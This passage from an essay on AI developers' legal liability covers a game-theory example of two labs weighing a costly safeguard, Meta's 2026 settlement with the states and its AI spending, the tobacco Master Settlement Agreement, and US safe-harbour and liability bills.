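A lab that was growing to pay a legal debt should slow down after settling. Anthropic kept expanding after it settled *Bartz* and signed far larger computing contracts. That counts against the legal explanation, although a settlement might also spur growth by making investors more willing to fund the lab. A supplier that released a lab from a large computing contract would test the rival explanation, that labs chase revenue to pay for such contracts. If the lab then pursued revenue less aggressively while its lawsuits continued,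 the contract had probably been driving its growth.

Developers with little exposure to American courts are another useful comparison. The Chinese company Zhipu listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 without facing anything like the suits against OpenAI, so a lab can want a listing even without a legal threat. But this is only one example, and a fair comparison would have to account for differences in computing costs and access to private investment.

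Internal documents would be more direct evidence. A board paper recommending advertising partly to build up a fund for damages would strongly suggest that lawsuits mattered, and plaintiffs might obtain one through discovery. Monthly records of the staff and computing assigned to safety would show whether safety work shrank after a legal setback or a rise in computing bills, or before a funding round.

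OpenAI's copyright cases in New York may provide the next test, but a ruling on fair use would be hard to interpret. If the court decided that OpenAI had no right to train on the disputed text, the company would owe more for past training and its future models would be more expensive to build. Either might lead it to change its plans. A ruling only on damages for books it had already downloaded would be a clearer test.

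## How rivals and industry-wide rules change a lab's response

A safeguard that makes a chatbot stricter or slower may send customers to a rival, and losing them can cost a lab far more than building the safeguard. The standard model leaves out this loss because it includes no competitors. The size of the loss depends partly on whether the rival faces the same lawsuits.

### Two labs and one safeguard

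Suppose two labs sell similar chatbots, and a safeguard would save either of them $1 billion in expected damages. The safeguard would cost a lab $3 billion in lost customers if its rival did not adopt it, but only $0.5 billion if both did, because few people would give up chatbots altogether. Each lab would be $0.5 billion better off if both adopted the safeguard, but a lab that adopted it alone would be $2 billion worse off, so neither will go first.

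A conversation between the two chief executives might not solve this. Suppose $2.5 billion of the $3 billion in lost business goes to the rival.

| | Rival adopts the safeguard | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| Lab adopts it | Gains $0.5 billion | Loses $2 billion |
| Lab does not | Gains $2.5 billion | No change |

Each lab now does better by not adopting the safeguard, whatever the other does, so the labs would need someone to enforce an agreement to adopt it. If less than $0.5 billion went to the rival, they would only need to trust each other, because each lab would want to adopt the safeguard if it expected the other to do so.

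Antitrust law also makes it harder for labs to coordinate. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that labs could break antitrust law just by sharing safety information with each other, and suggests that a third party should pass it between them. An agreement between two labs to make both their products less attractive would look even more suspicious.

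Higher damages could lead both labs to adopt the safeguard without any agreement. If it saved each lab $3.5 billion in damages, each would adopt it regardless of what the other did. If only one lab were subject to American courts, that lab would still adopt the safeguard for a net gain of $0.5 billion, but customers worth $2.5 billion would move to a rival with no safeguard and no liability. Some of the injuries would then occur among the rival's customers. A rule that bound both labs would protect all the customers, and each lab would gain even if the safeguard saved it only $1 billion in damages.

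These numbers are based on the assumption that customers dislike the safeguard. Schools and hospitals might pay extra for it, in which case a lab would gain by adopting it first.

### Meta's settlement with the states

Meta negotiated over this problem in August 2026. The case was about Facebook and Instagram, so it is only indirect evidence about AI products, but Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, are also frontier labs.

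State attorneys general accused Meta of encouraging children and teenagers to use its platforms excessively, misleading the public about the risks and collecting data from children under 13. Four of the states took the company to trial in Oakland on 18 August. Meta had warned that damages could exceed $1.4 trillion, nearly its whole market value (Gioino, 2026, *Don't praise Meta 'for what the court orders them to do'*). Meta settled with 52 attorneys general eight days after the trial began, without admitting wrongdoing. The deal still needed a judge's approval (California Attorney General, 2026, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*).

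JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) values the main agreement at up to $17.1 billion and notes that Texas announced a separate settlement of more than $1 billion. Meta (2026) announced a combined figure of about $18 billion, which it will pay in annual instalments over ten years. It owes about $12.7 billion of this whatever its competitors do. The rest, and some of the limits on teenagers, depend on what YouTube and TikTok do.

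| Term | Meta alone | If YouTube and TikTok join |
|---|---|---|
| Default daily limit | Two hours across Facebook and Instagram | One hour on each app |
| Default night-time block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| How long these two limits last | Five years | Ten years |
| Meta's total payment | About $12.7 billion | About $18 billion |

Teenagers need a parent's permission to turn off the daily limit, and direct messages are exempt from both restrictions. The stricter daily limit would matter most to a teenager who uses only one of the apps, while someone who splits two hours equally between the apps would notice no difference.

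*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the conditions also cover Snap, which Meta left out of its announcement. According to Meta, YouTube and TikTok would each have to pay a matching $5.3 billion and introduce age checks, a night-time block and a one-hour limit.

On commercial grounds alone, the rivals should refuse to join, since they would avoid the payment and might pick up teenagers who had used up their time on Instagram. The threat of being sued themselves could change their minds. Connecticut's attorney general told TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat, "You're next." A commentator quoted by Scientific American thought YouTube and TikTok had every incentive to join rather than face the states in court.

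The conditions also give the states a financial reason to pursue the other two companies. If both joined on the terms Meta described, the states would collect about $16 billion more, a third of it from Meta. Meta would pay its share over several years and accept tighter limits, but it would lose fewer teenagers to its competitors. Meta has publicly urged both companies to join, which may show how much it values equal terms, though the appeal was also good publicity and spread the blame.

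The settlement controls Meta's conduct more closely than a payment for past harm would. An independent auditor will have access to staff, systems and internal documents, and Meta must write a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds. The auditor's recommendations are otherwise not binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states would apparently have to keep the reports confidential, so parents could not judge the results for themselves.

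Critics doubted that the changes went far enough. Jennifer King of Stanford University pointed out that the deal does not change infinite scroll, and Meetali Jain objected that it relies too heavily on parents. New Mexico and Florida stayed out of the deal. New Mexico had already won its own case, and Florida's attorney general called the payouts "peanuts", according to Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment site.

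The nine states suing OpenAI could use the settlement's structure by offering the company one set of limits for now and a stricter set that would apply once Google and Anthropic accept it too. OpenAI would then have less reason to fear losing customers by agreeing to the stricter set.

### What the settlement did to Meta's AI spending

Meta's accounts are a rare record of how a frontier lab responds to a very large legal bill. In its July results, before the settlement, Meta (2026) told investors that it would spend $130 billion to $145 billion on capital projects in 2026 and warned that trials over young users might lead to a material loss. In August it said that it expected a charge of about $10 billion, which its expense forecast had not included, but that its other July forecasts still stood.

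Meta's charge came to $9.89 billion, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Operating profit fell to $12.99 billion from $20.54 billion a year earlier, but would have risen to about $22.88 billion without the charge. Meta did not cut its investment plans.

| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal charges | $2.40 billion | $9.89 billion (settlement only) |
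| Capital spending | $31.08 billion | $34.91 billion |
| Free cash flow | $0.78 billion | −$2.12 billion |
| Capital spending forecast for 2026 | $130–145 billion | $135–145 billion |

Gerut (2026) reports in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* that Meta's capital spending had nearly doubled in a year. In the same quarter, Meta launched Muse Wonder, which it called its first frontier model (Meta, 2026).

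Meta could carry on because the charge reduced its reported profit long before it had to pay most of the cash. The guaranteed payments average $1.27 billion a year, less than 1 per cent of Meta's planned capital spending for 2026, and it held $90.3 billion in cash and securities at the end of June. It had also already found other money for AI by borrowing $24.9 billion in the second quarter and buying back no shares in the first half of the year, after buying back $22.9 billion in the same period of 2025.

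This is good evidence that a rich lab can pay for past conduct without cutting capability work. It is weaker evidence that the settlement had no effect, because Meta might otherwise have raised its forecast further. The accounts also do not show what happened to safety staff. Meta announced about 8,000 job cuts in May, three months before the settlement, but its results do not break them down by type of work.

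### How the tobacco settlement moved the cost to smokers

The Master Settlement Agreement of 1998 covered nearly the whole American cigarette industry. The four largest companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years, and to keep paying after that. They also accepted limits on marketing, including a ban on cartoons and most outdoor advertising. The states had sued over the past cost of treating smokers, but each company's annual payment depended on how many cigarettes it was currently selling.

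Whether tobacco companies owe a fixed sum or an amount per pack determines who pays. Suppose an industry sells 10 billion packs a year at a profit of 40 cents each, or $4 billion. If a court orders the companies to pay a fixed $5 billion a year, the payment doesn't change their most profitable price, so they can't recover it by charging more, and they go bankrupt. Suppose instead that they owe 50 cents on each pack sold. They all raise their prices by 50 cents, and smokers buy 5 per cent fewer packs. The states receive $4.75 billion a year, and the industry still earns $3.8 billion, which is $200 million less than before.

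The economists Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer made this argument in *The Tobacco Deal* (1998), which mainly analysed a national settlement proposed in 1997 that Congress never enacted. They estimated that it would have cost the companies about $1 billion a year and raised about $13 billion a year for governments, mostly from smokers. They thought a deal like this suited everyone negotiating it but left out the people on whose behalf many of the lawsuits had been brought. They saw similar flaws in the 1998 agreement and warned that companies elsewhere could use such settlements to collude.

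Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds raised their wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack on the day the states signed the settlement. Americans bought over 6 per cent fewer cigarettes in 1999, a faster fall than in the previous few years. California also raised its cigarette tax by 50 cents a pack that January, which contributed to the fall. Higher prices reduce smoking, so the settlement probably improved public health even though smokers paid for it.

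*Impacts of the Master Settlement Agreement on the tobacco industry* (2004), by Frank Sloan and colleagues, found that the tobacco companies' domestic tobacco revenue rose and concluded that the settlement had done them no major harm.

The agreement guarded against new companies undercutting the signatories' higher prices. If the signatories lost more than a small share of the market to companies outside the deal, they could reduce their payments to the states. A state could protect its payments by passing and enforcing a law that made outsiders put a similar amount per cigarette into escrow, an account held against future claims. Nearly every state passed one. Small companies that joined the agreement quickly could keep selling about as much as before without paying. Outsiders' market share still grew from under 1 per cent in 1997 to about 8 per cent in 2003.

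Gioino describes the tobacco terms as the opposite of Meta's, because the tobacco terms protected companies that signed from rivals that didn't. But both deals give the states a reason to bring in companies that haven't signed, because the states collect less from the signatories if the others stay out.

Long-term payments also gave the states an interest in the companies' survival. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion over its "light" cigarettes and required a $12 billion bond before it could appeal. The company said the bond might prevent it from making its next settlement payment. Dozens of states, some of which had already borrowed against the settlement money, supported a smaller bond, and the judge reduced it. States that expect ten years of instalments from Meta could likewise have an interest in its survival.

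A settlement like this would suit frontier labs better than their customers. Labs could pass on a charge of $2 a month per subscriber if they all had to pay it. But, like the 1986 vaccine tax, a flat charge would not reward a safer design.

### Spending on the law instead

A lab can also reduce its liability by persuading lawmakers to change the rules. If it expects to pay $1 billion in damages, a $50 million campaign with a 10 per cent chance of abolishing that liability would save it $100 million on average. Unlike the safeguard in the two-lab example, the campaign would not drive away customers. The lab's rivals would benefit equally, which gives each lab a reason to let the others pay, but labs can share the cost through trade associations and political groups.

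Political groups focused on AI already raise sums this large in the United States. Leading the Future, which is backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has raised more than $100 million to oppose what it sees as excessive AI regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports stronger safeguards. Both groups campaign on AI policy in general, so these sums don't measure what labs spend on liability.

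Several proposals would create a safe harbour, a rule that shields a firm from some liability if it meets stated conditions. The AI LEAD Act would instead make developers easier to sue.

| Proposal | Change to liability | Main conditions | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | Shields frontier developers from liability for "critical harms" | No intent or recklessness; published safety and transparency reports | Before the state senate in April 2026 |
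| Federal RISE Act | Shields developers when professionals use AI to serve clients | Published documentation; no recklessness or fraud | Introduced June 2025; sent to committee |
| California SB 813 | Gives certified developers a defence to some injury claims | Certificate from an approved private body | Introduced February 2025; did not pass that year |
| Federal AI LEAD Act | Lets victims, states and the federal government sue over defective AI | None; contracts cannot waive the liability | Introduced September 2025; sent to committee |

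The two federal bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

The Illinois bill has divided the labs most openly. It defines critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, from causes such as a biological weapon or an AI system acting on its own. It covers models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. *Wired* reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported the bill, arguing that it would focus on the most serious risks and help avoid conflicting state laws. Anthropic opposed the bill because the company wanted transparency rules to come with accountability.

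The best argument for the bill is that ordinary damages already do little to prevent a trillion-dollar accident, because of the judgment-proof problem. Illinois might therefore give up very little deterrence in exchange for published safety plans.

That argument fails for accidents that a lab could pay for. Suppose a lab with $100 billion has a 2 per cent chance of causing a $5 billion accident, and a $40 million safeguard would halve that chance. Under ordinary strict liability, the safeguard would cut the lab's expected damages by $50 million, so the lab would buy it. Under the Illinois bill, the lab would save nothing unless a court would consider it reckless to go without the safeguard. The bill would therefore most weaken the incentive to prevent accidents that cost more than $1 billion but no more than the lab's total assets. A lab that wasn't reckless would also be liable for a $900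 million accident but not for one costing slightly over $1 billion.

The RISE Act, introduced by Senator Cynthia Lummis, is narrower. It would protect a developer when a doctor, lawyer, engineer or other professional used its model to serve a client. The developer would have to publish a model card, which describes the model's tests and limits, and the specification for how the model should behave. It would have to update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new way the model fails.

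Supporters of the bill can argue that professionals already owe their clients a duty of care and are well placed to catch mistakes, especially with better documentation. The bill also rewards labs for disclosure, which ordinary litigation may discourage. But a doctor can't examine a model's training, and the developer could often fix a dangerous fault more cheaply than thousands of doctors could work around it. The bill would not affect the injury suits against OpenAI in which people used ChatGPT directly.

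SB 813 would rely on private certifiers approved by the state. It came from an idea promoted by Fathom, a non-profit where Ball is a fellow. In Ball's version, labs would volunteer for inspection by one of several competing private bodies, which would check that they met a "heightened standard of care". Certified labs would be protected from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models. They would still have to obey consumer-protection law, so the states could bring suits like the ones now pending against OpenAI.

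Certifiers could update their standards faster than courts or legislatures, and would give a lab the clear advance guidance that Siliciano found missing from liability. But they would depend on labs for business, which gives them a reason to be lenient. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, with the government overseeing the certifiers.

A safe harbour for labs that meet a certifier's standard works only if those labs would otherwise face large liabilities. A lab would pay $200 million to meet the standard if misuse claims would otherwise cost it $500 million, but not if they would cost it $100 million. An easy safe harbour can therefore draw labs away from a demanding one. A lab that could escape liability for a catastrophe by publishing a report, as in Illinois, would have less reason to accept strict inspections.

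Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed the AI LEAD Act to settle whether AI is a product. The bill would make developers liable for defective designs, inadequate warnings and broken promises about a product. A company that used someone else's model could also be liable if it substantially changed or deliberately misused the model. States could still pass stronger laws.

A single national rule would help with the two-lab problem, because every developer selling in the United States would face the same basic liability. The strongest objection is that nobody has settled what makes a general-purpose model defective. A lab might respond to an unclear standard by hiring lawyers or, as DuPont did with implants, banning sensitive uses. The cost would also burden small, uninsured developers the most.

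### Developers beyond the reach of American courts

An American court can order a foreign lab to pay only if it has jurisdiction over the lab, and collecting the money is difficult if the lab keeps its assets abroad. The AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States to accept legal papers. That would make them easier to sue, but it would not help claimants collect money held abroad.

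European law deals with this by allowing some claims against parties based in the EU. From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply a revised directive that treats software, including AI, as a product. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, an injured person may be able to claim from its importer or authorised representative. American claimants could similarly sue a US company that built a service on a foreign model, if that company had done something wrong.

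Open-weight models are harder to cover. Their developers publish the trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can run and alter the model. Ball notes that these developers often cannot monitor how people use their models, and that a malicious user can remove the safeguards, frequently with little computing power. If courts held developers liable for every such use, their main remaining precaution would be to withhold the weights, which would also take the model away from researchers and small companies that use it well.

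Competition from open-weight models can make a safeguard look more useful to a lab than it is to the public. Suppose a lab blocks 100 fraudsters and 60 of them switch to an open-weight model that works just as well for fraud. The lab has removed its liability for all 100 but prevented fraud by at most 40 of them.

Labs can use foreign competition to argue for weaker liability at home. The two-lab example suggests that this argument is reasonable if most customers would leave for an unregulated rival, because American labs would then lose a lot of business and liability would protect few people. People looking for an unrestricted companion chatbot seem more likely to leave than a bank, which has its own regulators and needs a supplier it can sue.
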